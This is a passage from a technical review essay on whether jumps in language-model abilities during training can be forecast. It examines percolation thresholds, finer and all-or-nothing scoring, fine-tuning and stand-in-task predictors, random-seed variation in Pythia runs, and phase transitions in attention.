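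If *R* is below 1, each round reaches fewer new entities than the last, and the cluster stays small. Its average size is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, or 1/(1 − *R*) entities. At half the threshold value of *p*, *R* is 0.25 and the average is 1.3 entities. At 90% of the threshold, *R* is 0.81 and the average is 5.3. If *R* is above 1, the cluster can keep growing until it takes up a sizeable share of the network. The threshold is where *R* = 1, so

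*p*_c = 1/√(|*E*||*K*|).

There are |*E*||*K*| possible links, so the expected number at the threshold is *p*_c × |*E*||*K*| = √(|*E*||*K*|). This calculation ignores loops, where two routes lead to the same node, but loops are rare in a large network below the threshold. In their derivation, Lubana and colleagues subtract 1 from |*E*| and |*K*| because the link by which we arrive at a node doesn't lead anywhere new. This correction is negligible for large networks.

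One class of the invented language has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which makes 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold for the class to become connected is √162,000, or about 402 links, which is 0.25% of the pairs. Because 15% of the pairs can occur in the training data, the data has far more links than the class needs. If the class had four times as many properties, 7,200, the threshold would double to √648,000, or about 805 links, and the required share of possible pairs would fall by half.

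Above the threshold, let *x* be the share of entities in the large cluster and *y* the share of properties. An entity is outside the cluster only if none of its links leads to a property inside it. In a large random network, this gives

*x* = 1 − exp(−*p*|*K*|*y*) and *y* = 1 − exp(−*p*|*E*|*x*).

When *x* and *y* are small, combining the two equations gives approximately *x* = *Rx* − *cx*², where *c* is a positive number that depends on the ratio of entities to properties. Dividing by *x* gives *x* = (*R* − 1)/*c*. Since *R* equals (*p*/*p*_c)², *R* − 1 is close to 2(*p* − *p*_c)/*p*_c near the threshold. The cluster therefore grows in proportion to *p* − *p*_c, with an exponent of 1.

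When every entity has twenty properties, as in the invented language, the largest cluster in a very large network contains about 4% of the nodes at *p* 5% above the threshold, about 8% at 10% above, and about 14% at 20% above. The transition is second-order because this share rises continuously from zero.

The power of 1 also depends on no node having vastly more links than the rest. If links are spread unevenly enough across nodes, the power is greater than 1 and growth begins more slowly. Natural language might be such a case, since a few words are much more common than the rest.

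### From the network to a training run

The percolation calculation becomes a prediction about training only with some further assumptions, which differ in how secure they are:

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The pairs seen in training form a bipartite graph | Exact, by definition |
| Random links produce a threshold at 1/√(\|*E*\|\|*K*\|) | Exact in the limit of a very large graph |
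| The number of links grows in proportion to the training steps | Approximation, good while few pairs have repeated |
| The transformer accepts an unseen pair once a chain of links connects it | Analogy |
| The descriptive type check rises when the largest cluster forms | Analogy |

If all of them hold, the descriptive type check should begin to rise at a step proportional to √(|*E*||*K*|). With the number of entities fixed, that step should be proportional to the square root of the number of properties.

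Lubana and colleagues tested this prediction on the runs with 14,800 to 38,800 properties. If the onset is proportional to |*K*| to some power α, dividing the number of steps by that power of |*K*| should put all the onsets at the same point on the horizontal axis. For the descriptive type check, the onsets lined up at α = 0.5. The result was the same with two classes instead of ten, and with 1,800 entities instead of 900.

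The match is informative because a simpler explanation predicts a different power. If the transformer only had to see each property a certain number of times, the power would be 1, because each property becomes rarer in proportion to the number of properties. The onset would then come 2.6 times later for the largest language than for the smallest. Percolation predicts 1.6 times later, as observed. When the researchers proposed the model, they already knew that more properties delayed the rise, but the size of the delay was a further test.

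They could not measure the order parameter, because they had no practical way to determine which words belong to the largest cluster inside a transformer. They used several substitute scores, and for some of these they also had to rescale the vertical axis before the curves lined up. One substitute was the average probability that the transformer gave to a valid property. Powers between 0.5 and 1 aligned its curves reasonably well, although 0.5 aligned the onsets better.

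A bigger difficulty is that the percolation model predicts the onset far too early. Each training step has 128 sentences, of which about 32 are descriptive, or about three per class. At that rate, a class would collect 402 links in about 130 steps. Even if the transformer learned only one pair for every four descriptive sentences, as the researchers assumed when they estimated the effect of memorisation, it would pass the threshold after about 500 steps. The main rise in the type check began at around 10,000 steps. By then, each pair in the training data had appeared 1.3 times on average, so many sentences repeated an earlier pair and the number of links was no longer growing in proportion to the steps. The model therefore gives the right shift in the onset for reasons that may be only partly right.

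Part of the gap may come from the length of the chains. Lubana and colleagues note that the correspondence with percolation is precise only if the transformer can use chains of any length. Their approximation for shorter chains gives a rough estimate for a transformer that could use only chains of three links, like the one from lawyer to stoic. A class would then need about 3,000 links before a typical entity could reach most of the properties. The number of links needed would grow with the number of properties to the power 2/3, making the onset in the largest language 1.9 times later instead of 1.6. The number of properties varies only by a factor of 2.6, which is a rather narrow range for telling these powers apart.

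### The unexplained delay in unscrambling

For unscrambling descriptive sentences, the onset shifted with a power of 1.5, or close to 2 with twice as many entities. One might have expected it to shift by the same amount, since unscrambling also requires the transformer to deal with entities and their properties. Lubana and colleagues have not explained the difference, but they suspect that the transformer also has to learn a mechanism for unscrambling, and that this takes longer in a more complex language.

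Other scores from the same task give this idea some support. The researchers measured how highly the transformer ranked the correct property among all properties, and how often the correct one fell within a top group the size of one class. These scores are closer to a test of whether the transformer has learned which words belong together, and their curves roughly lined up at a power of 0.5. Accuracy lined up at 1.5, and the loss on the correct sentence at 2. The transformer may therefore have learned the classes on the schedule that percolation predicts, but learned to use them for unscrambling on a different one. These differences also mean that the choice of score can change when a transition appears to happen within a single task.

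### Predicting a shift is different from giving a warning

The percolation model predicts how the training step at which a jump begins shifts when the data change. Suppose the score on the descriptive type check begins to rise at step 10,000 in a language with 18,000 properties. For a language with 36,000 properties and otherwise identical training, the predicted onset is 10,000 × √2, about step 14,100. A forecaster needs one completed run and the number of properties in each language, and can make the prediction before the second run begins.

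A structure test requires measurements from the run in progress, and it can in principle detect that this run is ahead of schedule or behind it. The percolation formula, like the one Aoyama and colleagues use for induction heads, gives the same answer for every seed. Under the formula, the onset depends on the number of sentences rather than the number of steps, so doubling the batch size should halve the number of steps before the onset. Halving the share of descriptive sentences should double that number, and doubling the number of entities should delay the onset by a factor of 1.4. These predictions would be useful further tests because they follow from the same reasoning and do not depend on varying the number of properties.

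To apply the formula elsewhere, a forecaster has to know what the nodes and links are. *From Approximation to Emergence* restates the model more generally, with concepts or regularities of grammar as nodes and the ways they can combine as links. In this version, a capability appears if and only if the network percolates. This covers many more capabilities, but it provides no way to count the nodes in a natural language, so the threshold can't be calculated. The "if and only if" is also stronger than the experiment supports, because the transformer's ability to unscramble descriptive sentences followed a different schedule from the network that was supposed to explain it.

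## Second view: use finer scores, fine-tuning or stand-in tasks

A forecaster may be able to anticipate a jump without knowing what structure lies behind it. If a test gives credit only for complete success, a model may improve steadily before its score moves, and a finer score would show this. Where finer scores don't help, the forecaster can fine-tune weaker models on the task, or track other tasks whose scores tend to rise along with the score on this one. These methods require no hypothesis about what the tasks have in common and, unlike Howe's forecasts, don't rely on finding precursors inside the network.

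### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps between model sizes come from the scoring method. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰, and it gets 10 × (1 − *p*) tokens wrong on average.

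| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while accuracy stays near zero for the first few rows and then rises steeply. A small test makes the contrast sharper because it often can't distinguish a model with very low accuracy from one with no ability. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero about nine times out of ten.

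Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. The improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

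They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. An earlier researcher had identified jumps there by hand, and more than 92% of them appeared under two all-or-nothing scores: exact string match and picking the right multiple-choice option. That figure partly depends on how many of the tasks use those scores. Some jumps may also be due to chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families give tens of thousands of combinations in which to find one.

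Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that some reported jumps are artefacts, and they do not rule out real ones. Their language-model evidence compares finished models of different sizes, but the arithmetic also applies to a training run in which *p* rises smoothly.

### The reply from Lubana and colleagues

A smooth score is useful only if it measures progress on the task. Lubana and colleagues give the example of adding 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so both have a token edit distance of 1 from the correct answer, 21, even though 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. Token edit distance ignores place value, so it may improve smoothly without showing whether the model is getting better at addition.

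The example is less decisive than it looks, because a model that could add the units but not the tens might well answer 11. Which answer shows more progress depends on how the model learns to add. The example does show that evaluators have to justify a finer score from the structure of the task, so this approach still relies partly on structure. But it isn't evidence that the ability itself appears suddenly.

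Their own experiment with the invented language offers some support for finer scores, since partial credit for unscrambling signalled the coming jump as early as the grammaticality test did.

### Jumps that remain under finer scores

Some jumps still appear when the score is changed. Olsson and colleagues, for example, found the induction jump using a continuous scale, measured in nats. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence for more complex tasks in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until their average training loss had fallen to about 2.2 nats, and then began to improve. Those four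 were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues tried two continuous scores: the probability of the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Lower Brier scores are better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores

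(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

while one that is certain of a wrong option scores 2. The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning the right ones. The probability of the right option started to rise only at the threshold.

Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps in the performance of LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappear by switching to the Brier score. But a smooth improvement in that score is evidence of growing ability only once the score is better than guessing would produce.

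Du and colleagues found that performance climbed gradually once the loss had passed the threshold, so the jumps they found are changes of slope. All three model sizes followed the same curve, which suggests that once one model has passed the threshold, a developer can expect another model trained on the same data to start improving at the same loss. This forecast requires a model that already has the ability, and it doesn't carry over to other training data, where the same loss can mean something different.

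A less demanding test format can also reveal an ability earlier in training. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports tests on checkpoints from a single run of OLMo 7B. Early in training, the model did better on analogies when it only had to choose between answers than when it had to produce one. It also predicted words better when the researchers read its probabilities directly than when they asked it about the next word.

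### Counting rare successes

Often only complete success matters. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps the all-or-nothing score but measures it more finely. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, usually with a limit of 100,000 attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000.

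They trained two series of models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the models up to 1.5 billion to predict the success rate of the largest. Their formula is

success rate = exp(−*c* × *N*^−α),

where *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and α come from the smaller models. It follows from the same reasoning as Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation: if the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of model size, multiplying the token probabilities gives this curve. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, *c* was 3.54 and α was 0.29, with *N* in billions. The curve gives success rates of 0.1% at 0.1 billion parameters, 1.3% at 0.5 billion and 4.3% at 1.5 billion.

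Hu and colleagues made each prediction for the 2.4-billion-parameter model in two ways, with one curve for the whole test and with a separate curve for each question:

| Task and training data | Actual success rate | Predicted, one curve | Predicted, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and general text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
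| Date Understanding, code and general text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and general text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The abstract highlights the first row, where the prediction was off by only 0.05% of the actual value. With separate curves, the other errors were about 3%, 2% and 19%. All of these predictions extrapolate only a short way. The largest model was 1.6 times the size of the next one and, at 20 training tokens per parameter, used about 2.6 times as much compute.

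The method had more trouble with eight tasks that require a model to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula allows. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models failed in all 100,000 attempts, which left too few measurements. Hu and colleagues call the faster growth "accelerated emergence" and warn that it is hard to predict.

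Hu and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that these tasks need several reasoning steps, but they proved that this would make success grow more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step limits overall success. The second was that a model contains two mechanisms for the task, which improve at different rates. While one mechanism produces nearly all the successes, the curve contains little information about the other, which may overtake it in a larger model. A curve based on two mechanisms fit the data better, but it also has more adjustable numbers, and they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

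PassUntil assumes that rare and frequent successes come from the same mechanism. Hu and colleagues tested the method only across model sizes, although one could also apply it to checkpoints from a single run. It does not work on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where guessing gives a 25% success rate and hides any small improvement.

### Fine-tuning weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a way to predict jumps while every available model is still close to guessing. Like Du and colleagues, they saw jumps on MMLU even with a continuous score based on probabilities. They found that models begin to improve earlier if they are first fine-tuned on the task, and that more fine-tuning data moves this point earlier still. They measured this shift for different amounts of data to estimate where the point would be with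 almost no data, when the model has only a few examples in its prompt.

They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public model family, and fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model at many stages of training on different amounts of data. They described the results with two formulas:

score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

Here *L* is the model's training loss before fine-tuning, *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise above its floor *B*, and *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The researchers made their prediction by setting *D* to the number of examples in the prompt, then compared the prediction with the point at which the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had begun to improve without fine-tuning.

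All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true point. To find out how far ahead the method works, Snell and colleagues left out the later checkpoints of the small model and repeated the prediction. The lead below is the compute behind the earliest model that had the ability, divided by the compute behind the most advanced model used for the prediction:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Greatest lead in compute |
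|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These are the earliest successes, and on GSM8K one prediction from a later checkpoint narrowly failed. A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also fairly generous. Snell and colleagues estimated that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin solving APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, once their loss fell by a further 0.15 nats. That would require increasing the model size from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because LLaMA 2 has no model of that size.

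In principle, a forecast expressed as a loss can apply both to a later stage of the same run and to a larger model. Snell and colleagues tested the method across model sizes, since the 3-billion-parameter model never properly acquired the abilities. The method assumes that fine-tuning brings forward the same ability that ordinary training would eventually produce. The researchers do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an ability it already has. They also expect the method to be less reliable for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

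### Training on task-like data

Ordinary training data can have the same effect as fine-tuning if it contains material that resembles the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) attributes much of the apparent progress between older and newer models to this effect. The researchers compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same training compute, models from after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. After every model was fine-tuned on the same task-related data (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 examples for mathematics), the gaps shrank to about half a point.

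The jumps between model sizes also gradually disappeared as models received more task-related training, and improvement became visible in much smaller models. This held even for MMLU, where switching to a different score had not been enough to remove the jump. The result supports the main observation behind Snell and colleagues' method across many more model families.

The models had partly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no significant advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, when the test compared the probabilities of the possible answers. The newer models did much better than older ones when the test listed the options and asked them to pick one, as MMLU does. Several tasks require skill with this format, so a sudden gain in it could raise scores on many benchmarks together and look like the emergence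 of knowledge or reasoning. This skill can't fully explain the MMLU results, because Du and colleagues found steady improvement on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

A jump can therefore move when the data change, even if model size and compute stay the same. A model can also score no better than guessing because it has had little training on that kind of question, and a modest amount of fine-tuning may then reveal the ability.

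### Stand-in tasks

A stand-in task is an easier task whose score is already informative while the target ability is still absent. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, proposed choosing such tasks by two criteria. Relevance is how closely scores on the candidate task correlate with scores on the target across many existing models. Robustness compares two groups of small models:

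robustness = variance between models trained on different data ÷ variance between models that differ only by chance.

A high value means the score reflects the training data more than luck. The prediction is a weighted average of the chosen tasks, with more weight for those that do well on both criteria.

*Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (2026) applies the method to tool use, the ability to use external programs. Of 42 candidate tasks, those most relevant to the tool-use benchmark T-Eval mainly tested reasoning and problem-solving. But early models get low, erratic scores on several of these, such as HumanEval and GSM8K, so the researchers examined six tasks with steadier early scores. C3, a Chinese reading test, had a robustness of 57, while OCNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, had a robustness of only 0.88. These values are rough because the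 chance variance comes from only three models, which also had less training than those in the other group.

Relevance also depended on the choice of models. When the researchers ranked the candidate tasks using different random samples of models, two top-ten lists shared only about three to five tasks on average.

In the main test, they trained models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters in six configurations each, combining three ways of filtering the data with two learning-rate schedules. (The learning rate sets how much each step changes the parameters.) They used the stand-in scores to predict which configurations would end up better at tool use after fine-tuning. Six configurations make 15 pairs, and the table gives the number of pairs in the wrong order on T-Eval and on a second benchmark, CIBench:

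| Training tokens so far | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.4 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 trillion (end) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best results came at the end of training, when no further gains remained to be predicted. Ranking by loss then put 6 to 10 pairs in the wrong order, while ranking by a plain average of the stand-in scores put 5 to 8 in the wrong order.

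The early results understate how well the method compares datasets, because they count three ties as errors. The ties occurred because the stand-in scores were identical for the two schedules at the first two checkpoints. Without them, the method ordered all 12 remaining pairs correctly for the larger model and 10 of 12 for the smaller one, after a seventh of the training. But those 12 pairs depend on the order of three datasets, which a random guess would get right one time in six.

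The method uses an early checkpoint to predict the outcome at the end of the same run. It predicts which run will do best, but not when a jump will happen. Zhang and colleagues measured tool use only after fine-tuning, so a natural comparison would have been to fine-tune the early checkpoints on tool use and test them directly, following Snell and colleagues' approach. Zhang and colleagues did not include this comparison.

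The method assumes that the stand-in tasks and tool use draw on shared underlying skills, but it doesn't require identifying those skills. A correlation across existing models is indirect evidence for this assumption, and the correlation may not hold for a model trained on very different data. Zhang and colleagues also assume that repeated runs with the same settings give consistent results, which is doubtful for some abilities. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, some small Pythia models learned a simple repetition task, while others of the same size that differed only in random seed never did.

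## Third view: timing is partly chance, and some jumps give no warning

Two models with the same size, data and settings can end up with different abilities because their random seeds differ. A forecaster who has studied one run in detail may therefore be wrong about the next, even if they correctly understand how the ability works. Some jumps may also give no warning. In what physicists call a first-order transition, the order parameter, which is the quantity that tracks the change, jumps suddenly and may show nothing unusual beforehand. The evidence about chance comes from large sets of repeated runs, while the argument about sudden jumps rests on a theory of a single attention layer.

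### Success and failure across seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers of several sizes, with 1 to 12 layers, on counting and addition. At each size, they changed only the seed, using 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the addition task, it writes the digits of the sum in reverse order. The models trained on short sequences and then had to handle longer ones.

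At many sizes, some models scored near failure and others near success, with few in between. Every one-layer model failed to count sequences of length 60, despite near-perfect accuracy at length 30. With two layers, about three-quarters of the seeds succeeded. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum capacity to succeed at all, and that above this minimum the odds of success change gradually with size.

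They found the same split in grammar. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main auxiliary correctly gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With 80 seeds per setting, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on such sentences. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger models applied one rule consistently, and which rule they applied depended on the seed.

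Exact-match accuracy can exaggerate a split, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued it does with jumps, so Zhao and colleagues also used continuous scores, and the humps remained. For MMLU, they reset the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a public model, and trained it further on mixtures containing different shares of MMLU questions, with 20 seeds per mixture. The results again fell into separate groups, and the loss on the test questions showed groups of weak models that accuracy had hidden. Average training loss formed a single smooth hump across seeds, so it did not show the split. The MMLU experiment is the closest to current practice, but it began with a finished model, so it provides little evidence about chance in a full training run.

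### How gradual odds produce a sudden curve

Suppose that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that the odds of success rise steadily over six model sizes. The last two columns show what two developers might see if each trained one model per size:

| Model size | Odds of success | Average over many runs | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
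| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 39% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 73% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

The average never rises by more than 17 points from one size to the next, but both developers see an 85-point jump, each at a different size. With these odds, about 55% of developers would see one clean jump. For nearly all the others, the score would fall again at some larger size, and they might attribute the drop to a faulty run.

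Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with real runs by following each seed across model sizes. They ranked the resulting curves by two existing measures, which both divide the total change in score by a typical step between neighbouring sizes. For the typical step, "linearity" uses the root mean square, which a single huge step inflates, while "breakthroughness" uses the root median square, which such a step barely affects. The scores 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 give 4 on both measures, while 0, 2, 3, 98, 100 give about 2 for linearity and 50 for breakthroughness. On the same task and at the same sizes, the five seeds with the highest linearity produced fairly smooth curves, and the five with the highest breakthroughness produced sudden jumps. Picking the extremes from hundreds of seeds exaggerates the contrast, but a developer with one run per size can't tell which kind of curve they have.

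Averages can also mislead. When the researchers widened the counting models without adding layers, average accuracy first fell and then rose. It fell because runs became less likely to succeed, while accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout.

If this account is right, a forecast for a new model size should be a probability, and one earlier run per size is not enough to estimate it. The results also affect structure tests, because in the grammar experiment, models that had learned the wrong rule did as well on familiar sentences as those that had learned the right one. A test could tell them apart only with sentences on which the rules disagree, so its designer would have to know about both rules.

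### Scattered emergence times in Pythia

Those experiments compared models after training. Baherwani and colleagues asked in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* whether chance also affects when a jump happens within a run. They used the fifty Pythia runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

Each task consisted of a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying task, the prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. The researchers counted an ability as having emerged if the correct token was the model's top prediction at the end of training. They set the emergence time at the midpoint between the first checkpoint that answered correctly and the one before it.

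All ten models learned to copy at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some smaller ones never did. The ability emerged at scattered points in training, although larger models learned it earlier on average. Results were similar for three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying the right person in a sentence, such as Mary when John is giving something away. Even small models learned to complete words early. Identifying the right person was harder, and many seeds still lacked this ability at sizes close to that of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

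Baherwani and colleagues tested each task with a single prompt because emergence times also differed between prompts for the same task, which blurred the trends. This makes the scatter hard to interpret, since some of it may reflect when a model learned to handle one particular string. When they tested the largest models on several copying prompts, only seven of the ten seeds could answer all of them, although all ten had solved the original one.

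Scoring a model on its top prediction is also all-or-nothing, which could have created the jumps. To check, the researchers plotted the probability of the correct token, which stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The rise may still have been more gradual than it looks, because there are gaps between Pythia's checkpoints.

### Patching in a later attention pattern

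Baherwani and colleagues also looked for what changed inside the models when the ability emerged, by comparing the first checkpoint that had it with the one just before. They gave both checkpoints the same prompt, then replaced the attention weights of one head in the earlier model with those from the later model. The earlier model still determined what information the head carried from each position.

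They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads that had only shifted attention to the first token, a common default that seems to carry little information about the task. Replacing the weights of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the later model's performance. No single head was enough to do this. In the copying task, for example, the model needed both a previous-token head and a head that attends to the token to be copied.

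This is causal evidence that the attention patterns were the missing part, since the earlier model could already use them once they were supplied. It is weaker evidence that 16 specific heads implement copying in general, because the researchers selected the heads and measured their effect on the same prompt. For the largest models, the top heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. In one seed the overlap was only 7%.

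The patching test can't give advance warning, because it uses attention weights from a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet when the forecast is needed. It suggests what to monitor, but the useful patterns appeared at about the same time as the ability. Monitoring them would give advance warning only if some formed well before the others.

An artificial task helps explain why learning an attention pattern might depend on luck. A one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones. Each output bit depended on three of the input bits and was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1. Knowing two of the three gives no information about the answer, so finding part of the pattern barely helps. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and fell abruptly whenever the model found the right inputs for another output. The timing and order of these drops varied with the random seed.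 When Baherwani and colleagues biased attention towards the right inputs, the model learned almost immediately.

More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each one searches separately. That would explain why larger Pythia models acquired abilities earlier and more reliably. But the task is an extreme case, because natural text usually rewards partial knowledge. The researchers also note that their Pythia tasks are simple and that all the models have fewer than a billion parameters.

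### What stays the same across seeds

Other measurements of the Pythia runs are much more regular. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, whatever their size or seed. The two outliers at the largest size were the only runs whose loss spiked suddenly, so their training had visibly gone wrong.

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared how models trained with different random seeds answered individual questions, scoring agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On two science tests, agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5, so models with almost the same accuracy often disagreed on particular questions. This helps reconcile the two pictures, because a benchmark average can rise at a predictable time while success on any one prompt remains hard to predict.

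Timing is also consistent for some parts of the network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured attention to the immediately preceding token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. This attention rose between about step 512 and step 2,000 in all of them, and the curves for different seeds of one size had an average correlation of 0.99. However, the heads responsible formed in different places, such as layer 3 with some seeds of the smallest model and layer 4 with others. A monitor that tracks one fixed head would therefore fail on a new seed, but one that takes the maximum over all heads, as Trott did, would not. Trott tested only 16 checkpoints per run, with the step number roughly doubling between the early ones and very few after step 1,000, so the study could have missed modest differences in timing.

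The training configuration affects when induction emerges far more than the seed does. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds each, and varying batch size and context length across them changed the average emergence time by a factor of about 25. In Howe's thirty runs with identical settings, the slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Chance seems to matter less for simple mechanisms that help with almost any text than for abilities that a small model may never acquire. But the evidence covers only a few abilities, and nobody has repeated a frontier-scale run often enough to check whether the pattern holds at that scale.

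Even when chance has a large effect on timing, it mainly undermines forecasts that use the time of a jump in one run to predict its time in another. A structure test can avoid this problem, but only if a signal appears before the jump, and some transitions may not produce one.

### Two order parameters for attention

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives order parameters, instead of guessing them, for a network with one layer and one attention head. The network receives sequences of 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five and must output the previous token at each position. The previous-token head that precedes an induction head performs the same operation.

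Their approach is Bayesian. They start with a probability distribution over random weights, update it on the training examples, and work out which attention pattern is then most probable. Because the tokens are random and no position is special, they expect the relevant patterns to reduce to a mixture of two:

attention = *u* × (equal weight on every position) + *c* × (all weight on the previous position).

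The two coefficients are the order parameters, *u* for uniform pooling and *c* for copying. (The paper scales *c* slightly differently.) Pooling gives the network the frequency of each token in the sequence, so if 10 of the 25 tokens are A, it can guess A with 40% probability. Copying always gives the right answer.

Most language models use softmax attention, which turns a head's raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *u* must therefore equal 1 − *c*, which leaves one free order parameter. With *c* = 0, every token gets a weight of 4%. With *c* = 0.5, the previous token gets 52% and each of the others gets 2%. Linear attention, a simpler variant common in theoretical work, omits the softmax step, so *c* and *u* can vary separately and can both be zero.

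The control parameter is the number of training sequences, and the two kinds of attention respond to it differently:

| Training sequences | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Makes no use of the context | Uniform pooling |
| 100 | Uniform pooling | Uniform pooling |
| About 300 | Copying begins to appear | Leaps to copying |
| 800 | Copying | Copying |

With linear attention, pooling grows continuously from zero in a second-order transition. The predicted onset is about 23 sequences, while the reported experimental onset is about 100. Copying then gradually replaces pooling, without a further phase transition. With softmax attention, the network goes straight from pooling to copying in a first-order transition, and its loss drops abruptly.

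### Why the leap may have no precursor

For each value of *c*, Lavie and colleagues calculate a quantity that acts as a free energy and is lower for more probable attention patterns. It includes a penalty for patterns that random weights rarely produce and a reward for fitting the data. The reward grows with the number of examples. For softmax attention near the transition, the plot of this quantity against *c* has two minima, one close to uniform pooling and one close to copying. The pooling minimum is lower when there is little data, but adding data lowers the copying minimum until, at about 300 sequences, it becomes the lower of the two.

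The switch is sharp because small differences in depth have large effects on probability. In the appendix's simplified form, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(Λ × difference in depth), where Λ is 750 in the experiments. A difference of 0.01 therefore makes the pattern in the deeper valley about 1,800 times as probable as the other.

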